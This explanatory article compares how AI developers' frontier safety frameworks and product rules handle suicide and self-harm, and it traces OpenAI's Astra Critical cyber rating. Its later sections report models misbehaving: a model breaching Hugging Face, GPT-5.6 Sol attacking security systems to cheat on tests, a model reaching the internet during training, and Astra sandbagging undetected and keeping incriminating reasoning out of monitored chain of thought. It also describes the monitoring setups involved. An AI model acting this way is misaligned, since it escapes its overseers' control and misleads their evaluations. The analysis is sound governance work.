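# How frontier AI safety frameworks treat self-harm risks

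## The two kinds of safety rules AI developers publish

Companies that build large AI models publish two kinds of safety rules. A frontier safety framework covers catastrophic risks from a company's most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons, and makes a model's release depend on its safeguards. Product safety rules cover everyday use of a chatbot, including its replies to people in distress. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse Spark) and xAI (Grok) publish both kinds, and all five address suicide and self-harm through their product safety rules.

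### Frontier safety frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks, that it proposed the idea in 2023. Companies would adopt a protocol for keeping the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level. Anthropic was the first to publish one. The version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy begins on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by researchers on AI governance, also credits Anthropic with the first policy of this kind. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), meant to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". The first version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page dates from 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies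 promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such protocols, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one.

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do, or help someone do, at which the company must have specified safeguards in place. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold called High for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches it if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help towards creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A higher threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison set capability thresholds,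 and nine (not quite the same nine) state conditions under which they would halt a deployment.

These rules are in use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, citing its Preparedness Framework as the basis for that judgement.

The companies deliberately keep the scope of these frameworks narrow. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says it wants the document to stay focused on those harms, and it leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly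 leave other risks to the companies' wider practices, so a harm's absence from a framework does not mean the company ignores it.

These frameworks can also cover harms that are not catastrophic. Cohere, a Canadian developer, included child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination in its framework, and the chip maker NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination at scale. However, METR's list of the dangers that the twelve frameworks cover has no entry for self-harm. The nearest entry is harmful manipulation, the use of models to distort people's beliefs or behaviour, and Google DeepMind limits that domain to misuse that could cause large-scale harm. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also have a harmful manipulation domain. OpenAI wrote its document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European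 Union, and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

### Product safety rules and where to find them

No single document holds the product rules. Four kinds of text carry most of them.

A usage policy tells people what they may not do with a model. xAI's policy of January 2025 prohibits using Grok to promote or facilitate harm to human life, including the user's own. A behaviour specification is the developer's public description of how the model should respond. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company revised the Model Spec that autumn to make explicit, among other things, that the model should pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. A system card, which Google calls a model card, is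 published with a model and reports its safety test results. A crisis protocol sets out the steps for guiding a person at risk towards help, from a helpline banner to human review.

The two kinds of rules overlap more than the companies' scope statements suggest. Anthropic used the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to discuss whether the model had crossed a frontier threshold for automating AI research, and the same card also covers the model's handling of self-harm. In its frontier framework, Meta has promised to publish a behaviour specification that covers refusal and redirection, to test its models against it and to report the results alongside its assessments of catastrophic risk. That specification could easily cover conversations about suicide, though Meta's description does not mention them.

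The table lists the frameworks alongside the documents on self-harm. Its information on the self-harm documents comes mainly from *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. The primer covers the documents as they stood in February 2026. The last column will go out of date faster than the others because every new model comes with a new card.

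| Developer | Frontier safety framework | Risk domains named | Documents that address self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement; the 2026 document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control | Model Spec; post on sensitive conversations, 27 October 2025, with an addendum to the GPT-5 system card |
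| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Post on protecting users' wellbeing, December 2025; Claude Opus 4.6 system card |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Gemini app safety and policy guidelines, undated; Gemini 3.1 Pro model card |
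| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, undated | Chemical and biological, cybersecurity, loss of control | Acceptable Use Policy for Llama; Llama Guard 3 documentation, undated |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 | Offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation, among others | Acceptable Use Policy, January 2025 |

The framework in Meta's row is undated, but Fortune (2026) reports that Meta tested Muse Spark, launched on 8 April, under an updated safety framework, which is probably this version. The self-harm documents are for Llama, Meta's earlier family of models. Llama Guard, a classifier (a model that labels text), has a category for suicide and self-harm. Meta offers it to outside developers who build on Llama, and they decide whether to switch it on.

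### What the words cover

"Self-harm" in its broad sense covers suicide, suicidal thinking and non-suicidal self-injury. Suicidal thinking ranges from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of ending one's life. Suicidal intent means intending to act on such thoughts, and may include a plan or preparations. Non-suicidal self-injury means injuring oneself without any wish to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain.

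Self-injury and suicidal thoughts can call for different kinds of help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for both, teaches people who injure themselves other ways to cope with strong emotion, while people with suicidal thoughts may need a written safety plan that lists warning signs, supports and emergency contacts. Yet the conditions overlap. Past self-injury is among the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk, and a person can move towards crisis and back within one conversation. Clinicians can judge severity with structured tools, notably the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, and can ask about a patient's history, which a chatbot usually has no information about. Saltz and Leibowicz treat suicide and self-injury together partly because AI systems still have trouble telling what a person intends, but they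 want detailed guidance to keep the two separate.

It also matters whether someone is asking for information or disclosing distress. A student who asks about research on suicide prevention may not be in distress, and the model can fail by refusing a harmless question. When someone confides suicidal thoughts without asking for anything, almost everything depends on how the model replies. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off the conversation may itself do harm, because it abandons someone in a crisis. The hardest messages combine a request for information with a disclosure of distress, either openly or with one hidden inside the other.

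Anthropic built this problem into the single-message tests it described in December 2025, which include three groups of messages that a keyword filter would treat much alike. One group contains clearly dangerous requests from users in crisis, and another contains benign requests, such as questions about prevention research. The third contains messages whose purpose is unclear, including fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress.

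### How many people are involved

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. The share of messages is smaller even though it includes a broader range of indicators, presumably because someone who raises suicide once in a week sends many other messages about other things.

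OpenAI based the estimates on its own traffic. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining the signs to look for, and had outside experts review them. It then used a detection system to flag conversations that matched. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

The main difficulty is that such signs are rare. Suppose that 150 in every 100,000 people show them, and that a detector finds nine in ten of those people while wrongly flagging one in a hundred of everyone else. (These error rates are invented for illustration.) It would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more who are at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it gives no error rates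 for its detector in the post and does not explain how far it corrected the 0.15% for them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The 0.15% also excludes people who hint at suicidal plans without stating them and people who say nothing about them to ChatGPT. The figure is based on what people typed, not on diagnoses. Adding it to OpenAI's separate estimates for signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%) would count some people more than once. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total either, since the same person may appear in many weeks.

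The post gives percentages but no head count. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, broadcast in August 2026, puts the number at more than 1.35 million people a week, if ChatGPT has the 900 million users claimed for it. The user count is newer than the post, but the share comes from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate. The total therefore assumes that the share had not changed in ten months, although the product and its users may have. About a million people a week seems reasonable as an order of magnitude, but the estimate is too rough for the second digit to mean much.

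Even a much lower count would mean a great many conversations, and in some of them people disclose things they have told nobody else. NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025. According to her mother, she had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that her family and therapist didn't know about. ChatGPT had recommended the US crisis line, 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

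### Two messages to the same chatbot

Two invented cases, both involving Claude, show how the two kinds of rules differ. In the first, a woman who mostly uses Claude to plan meals writes that she has had thoughts of suicide since losing her job. She mentions no plan and asks for nothing. Claude's training and the standing instructions it receives before every conversation are meant to make it reply with care and point her towards human support. A classifier also scans the conversation for signs of risk. If it flags her message, a banner shows her ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional in her country, and she decides whether to use them. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do not apply to her message.

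In the second case, a man with a science degree asks Claude to help him make a biological weapon. Anthropic had applied the relevant rules long before he typed anything. It has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce such weapons, and plans to maintain or improve the protections known as ASL-3 for that threshold. These include classifiers that guard against dangerous exchanges, controls on who may receive an exemption, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and security measures. In the design Anthropic outlined in October 2024, classifiers check both the request and the answer as the model produces it, and slower monitoring looks for anything they missed.

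The company also commits to publishing updates on these measures in its Risk Reports. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's post on suicide and self-harm reports how often its models responded appropriately in tests, but does not set a score that a model must reach before release.

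## How frontier frameworks choose their risk domains

Anthropic's capability thresholds don't cover a user telling Claude about her suicidal thoughts, because Anthropic has not made self-harm a risk domain. A developer chooses its risk domains before it tests a model against them, and a danger it leaves out gets no threshold or release condition under the framework. OpenAI has published its criteria for choosing domains, so its documents show in some detail how it adds and removes them.

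### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI begins with what its models can do and then asks what harm could come of it. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, OpenAI's name for a risk domain, if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

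1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model (an account of who or what could cause the harm, and how) ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using tools like those available in 2021.
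5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI does not publish how each category scores against its criteria, but its entry for biological weapons illustrates how they apply. The pathway to harm starts with a model giving a novice expert-level help and ends in an attack with a known biological agent. Specialists have written tests that follow this pathway through five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI describes millions of deaths and few safeguards in society that could prevent them. The High threshold's comparison with the tools of 2021 corresponds to the fourth criterion.

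The fourth criterion is broader than its name suggests, because an old harm can count as net new if AI makes it easier to cause, larger, or possible for people who could not have caused it before. Cyberattacks predate AI, for example, but a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. OpenAI defines High thresholds in general as capabilities that significantly increase *existing* routes to severe harm, and reserves the phrase "no ready precedent" for Critical thresholds. The fact that people died by suicide long before chatbots existed would therefore not settle whether self-harm meets this criterion.

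A bigger obstacle is that OpenAI designed the scheme for a different kind of danger. Its safeguards mainly address malicious users who exploit the model and misaligned models that cause harm by themselves. A conversation about suicide usually involves neither. The user is the person at risk, and the model may do damage simply by agreeing with them when it should have steered them towards help. OpenAI also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings, to find out the most that an attacker could get from it. The risk of self-harm depends instead on how the released version, with its safeguards on, responds to an ordinary person in distress.

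OpenAI decides whether to add a category. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models and recommends changes to the framework. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. Outside experts may advise but have no vote. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier framework from Meta partly informed the five criteria.

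### What counts as severe

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the footnote that gives this definition, OpenAI adds that its safety measures as a whole address many harms below this level. It says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

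Limiting which harms can hold up a release is defensible. If every harm could do so, staff working on biological weapons risks would have to compete for time with staff working on minor problems such as rude replies. But although the footnote mentions other measures, readers can't tell from it which harms each one covers or whether any of them can stop a release.

OpenAI also does not say whether the thousands of people in its definition must come to harm in one event or whether it would add up separate deaths over months or years. The difference matters much more for suicide than for a biological attack, because suicides happen one at a time, in different places, and each has several causes. The fifth criterion does not resolve this, since "instantaneous" suggests a single event while "irremediable" would describe any death. The wording on severity therefore supports more than one reading,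 though whether self-harm could meet all five criteria is a larger question.

Severity alone does not make a danger one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from that list to a second one, called Research Categories. It explained that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

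This list is for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI undertakes to develop threat models for them, to improve the ways of measuring them and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Besides nuclear and radiological weapons, there are four entries:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
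- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test from how the model performs in real use;
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people who oversee the model.

For the last two, OpenAI considers a model's "propensity" as well as its ability. The framework therefore already has room for dangers that come from how a model tends to behave, such as a bad reply to a suicidal person, but self-harm is on neither list.

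### How persuasion left the framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, came closer to addressing self-harm because it tracked persuasion as a risk category. A model would have reached the Critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the framework itself, OpenAI gave three reasons for the removal. First, it said other measures already dealt with persuasion: the Model Spec prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, its policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigated influence operations (coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion).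 Second, it said many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where a piece of media came from. Third, it said persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which require severe harm.

The last of these would be enough by itself, but OpenAI explains it least. When it made AI self-improvement a category of its own, it said the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. When it moved nuclear weapons, it described the practical barriers. For persuasion, it only refers to the definition of severe harm, without discussing why a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest could not lead to thousands of deaths.

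The other two grounds are mainly about politics. A ban on campaigning would not cover a model that deepens someone's despair in a private conversation, and labeling text as machine-generated would not help a person who already knows they are talking to a machine.

OpenAI said it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, "including on emotional well-being", and linked to its research on the emotional use of ChatGPT. It does not define relational capabilities, but presumably means a model's capacity to act as something like a companion to the user. The commitment to study these capabilities is weaker than the one a Research Category carries, because OpenAI promises no threat model and no regular review by the Safety Advisory Group.

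The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calling OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". He quoted the 2023 Critical threshold to show how serious a capability the company had stopped tracking. He also had o3, one of OpenAI's own models, evaluate the argument. Its output described the reasoning as coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a Research Category.

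The recommendation is a good one, though a chatbot's assessment of its developer's policy is weak evidence. OpenAI had just created a list for dangers that it could not yet measure well. Leaving persuasion off that list as well implies that it had no real potential even to contribute to severe harm, a strong claim that OpenAI did not argue for. In OpenAI's defence, the framework can only work if the list stays short, and tests of persuasion are harder to link to deaths than tests of laboratory skill. These are reasons not to set a threshold for persuasion, but they are poor reasons not to research it.

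Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have brought self-harm under the framework, though. The 2023 threshold describes a model that can convince almost anyone. Someone already thinking about suicide may need very little convincing, and a chatbot can harm that person by missing a warning sign or agreeing too readily. A model far below the Critical level for persuasion could still do this often. Removing the category is a more indirect loss. OpenAI measures Tracked Categories for every deployment the framework covers, so if it had kept the category, it would have had to keep testing how strongly its models influence users and report the results.

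OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, to which it had moved much of the subject. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation, human agency and care. Under the new text, models should help people make their own decisions, which is at least relevant to manipulation. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

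### The named domains, and the words that are missing

The table shows OpenAI's categories across three documents. The third, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses tiers, which are roughly equivalent to capability thresholds. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat OpenAI's earlier High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
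|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Tracked Category | Named, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked Category | Research Category | Named together with biological and chemical weapons; threat models still in development |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Tracked Category | Named, with three tiers |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Tracked Category, as model autonomy | AI self-improvement is a Tracked Category; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are Research Categories | Named, with three tiers, partly exploratory |
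| Persuasion and manipulation | Tracked Category | On neither list | Named as harmful manipulation, without a table of tiers |
| Suicide and self-harm | Not a category | On neither list | Not named |

The April 2025 framework does not contain the words "suicide", "self-harm" or "mental health", or mention emotional dependence. "Emotional well-being" occurs once, in the passage on persuasion. None of these terms appears in the chapter of the Frontier Governance Framework where OpenAI identifies its risks, sets its tiers and describes its response to incidents.

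The other developers' treatment of self-harm has to be inferred from the risk domains they name. Google DeepMind and xAI come closest, since both name harmful manipulation. The nearest domains at Anthropic and Meta are loss of control or misaligned AI. The domains for Microsoft and Amazon come from a METR list dated December 2025, and several companies have revised their frameworks since then. Such lists are good evidence that a framework sets no separate threshold for a danger, but weaker evidence that it never mentions the danger. OpenAI's framework, for example, mentions emotional well-being in passing but does not track it.

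### Harmful manipulation as the nearest domain

A little over a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from one framework, a similar risk, harmful manipulation, appeared in the other. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks "stemming from the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. These examples all concern the public, although the quoted words could also describe the manipulation of a single person.

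OpenAI has done much less work on manipulation than on the other three domains. It estimates how likely and severe the harm would be for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The other domains have a table of tiers, while manipulation has a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing before release.

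OpenAI has some reason not to set capability tiers for manipulation. An influence operation depends on who is using the model, how many accounts they run and whom they are trying to reach, and testing the model alone will reveal little of this. But OpenAI also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it judges acceptability partly by reviewing the tiers for each domain. Without tiers for manipulation, it has no stated level of capability at which this rule would apply.

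Suppose a man talks to a chatbot alone every night for several weeks, its replies reinforce his belief that his family would be better off without him, and he then harms himself. This case falls outside Google DeepMind's domain because nobody has misused the model and the harm is limited to one person.

OpenAI's definition leads to the same answer in slightly more steps. One could argue that the chatbot distorted the man's behaviour, but it is harder to show that the distortion was "strategic", since a model that agrees with whatever a person writes need not be pursuing any aim. The case must also meet the framework's general definition of systemic risk, which covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. This includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". Fifty is far fewer than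 the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, but the document ties that number to one incident, and a single death linked to a private conversation falls far below it.

Larger cases are less clear. If a hostile group used a model to send thousands of vulnerable people messages meant to deepen their despair, that would involve misuse, a strategy and many victims, so both companies' domains could apply. A faulty update is harder to classify. A developer might release a version that agrees with its users too readily, which would affect every conversation about suicide from the same day. More than 50 people might die, but it is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether that would be one incident or many. Even if it were one, the update would be an accident, which is hard to describe as the strategic distortion of anyone's behaviour. Google DeepMind's domain would exclude it regardless of the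 number of deaths, because that domain is limited to misuse.

OpenAI's definition of a different domain, loss of control, comes closest to covering harm to a single victim, because it includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It is unlikely to cover the case of the man above, though. Many legal systems treat encouraging suicide as a separate offence from murder. The tiers for this domain are also about models that evade human oversight, and a chatbot that answers a user's messages is not acting autonomously in the sense those tiers describe.

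The incident plan in the same document may cover self-harm. OpenAI says that the plan has a broad scope, including several types of safety incident, and that reports can come from users, regulators or the press. A death after a long conversation with ChatGPT could plausibly be reported through any of these channels, but OpenAI does not say whether it would qualify. If it did, staff would investigate the cause and work on a fix after the harm had happened, whereas a release condition is supposed to apply before then.

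### The rewrite that OpenAI has announced

OpenAI's criteria may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less specific. It said the company would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate, but gave no date.

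The new version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, although OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September, before the new version was out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. For the framework behind that judgement, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Other industries, such as aviation, already use them.

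OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, is the most recent text. It describes current safeguards and does not replace the framework. OpenAI distinguishes three stages, research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, the model's own behaviour and the controls around it matter more.

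The post partly overlaps with product safety rules, because classifiers and monitoring also protect the public, but it addresses the risks in the frontier framework. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI checks after release for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, the illicit copying of its models or misbehaviour by the models themselves, a list that does not include self-harm.

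The August announcement is also about containing and monitoring powerful models, and OpenAI does not suggest in it that the company is reconsidering which dangers to track. OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new text. For now, the five criteria of April 2025 still apply, as does the list of categories OpenAI drew up with them.

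## What happens when a model crosses a frontier threshold

The Preparedness Framework sets out, in order, the steps for determining whether a new model has reached a threshold in one of OpenAI's chosen risk domains and deciding what to do if it has. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took a model through these steps at the Critical level for the first time.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI applies the procedure to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards reports don't address. That includes every frontier model it plans to release and powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only its own staff will use. The procedure can apply again to an older model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for instance by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

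A covered model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for these tests in advance, which is a level of performance suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. The framework doesn't give the threshold scores. The tests measure proxies, such as answers to questions about fixing problems in laboratory work, so a high score suggests a dangerous capability but doesn't prove it, and a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

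Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". In a deep dive, experts may probe the model by hand, outside evaluators may run their own tests, or biologists may do laboratory studies. The group then makes an overall judgement based on the results and how sound the tests were.

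A model that crosses a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways this release could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. For misuse, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument: that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would stop them before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. At least one of these has to cover every plausible route to the harm.

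The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, such as different release conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches High. At Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because an intruder or an employee could misuse the model inside the company, or the model could cause harm by itself. For all three Tracked Categories, OpenAI must also "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

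The requirements at High vary more by capability. Models with High biological or cyber capabilities need safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and those with High cyber capabilities also need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Models with High AI self-improvement capabilities need only security controls.

OpenAI fills several pages of the framework with examples of safeguards for High models, but offers no equivalent list for Critical ones.

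### Astra at the Critical level

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day.

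OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding, as the framework calls for, because the extra safeguards also apply to models it forecasts will reach Critical. It introduced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and limits on network access, and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training.

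It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt described in the framework. OpenAI seems to have treated the August controls as the missing Critical standard, which would allow work that complied with them to continue. But it had not published such a standard beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether the controls met an existing standard or OpenAI set the standard as it went along.

The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training rewards a model for desired results. OpenAI later explained that the pause included some of Astra's training and came after a different model breached Hugging Face. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting for more secure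 environments.

By then OpenAI had also built a new monitoring system for training and tests that involve tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

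OpenAI had not been running monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Any system that bases safeguards on measured capability has this weakness, because a company that underrates a model will also apply too few safeguards to it. The Next Web also reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework.

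On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The expert tests matter most because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in real systems, while ExploitBench uses known ones.

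OpenAI reported test results for two risks, people misusing the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model's own refusals did not stop every attempt, OpenAI added classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky and a team that responds to new attacks around the clock. To test for unauthorised actions, it gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without their production safeguards, so this tested how they tend to behave rather than the controls around them.

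The other main safeguard was limiting access. The standard version refuses more advanced security work, including demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave the advanced capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

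OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, gives stronger safeguards and better alignment results as reasons for the release, but it also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform without being caught, it succeeded.

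That finding weakens one of the safeguards on which the release depends. OpenAI responds that the finding comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. This response is reasonable, though limited, and readers can weigh it only because OpenAI published the bad result with the good ones. OpenAI (2026) later noted in Astra's system card, on 22 September, that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions.

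The Critical rating changed how OpenAI built Astra and who could use all of it, but OpenAI still released the model. In November, OpenAI rated a more specialised model Critical and still offered it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The broadest stops of the year followed incidents. After a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

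### Anthropic without a pause pledge

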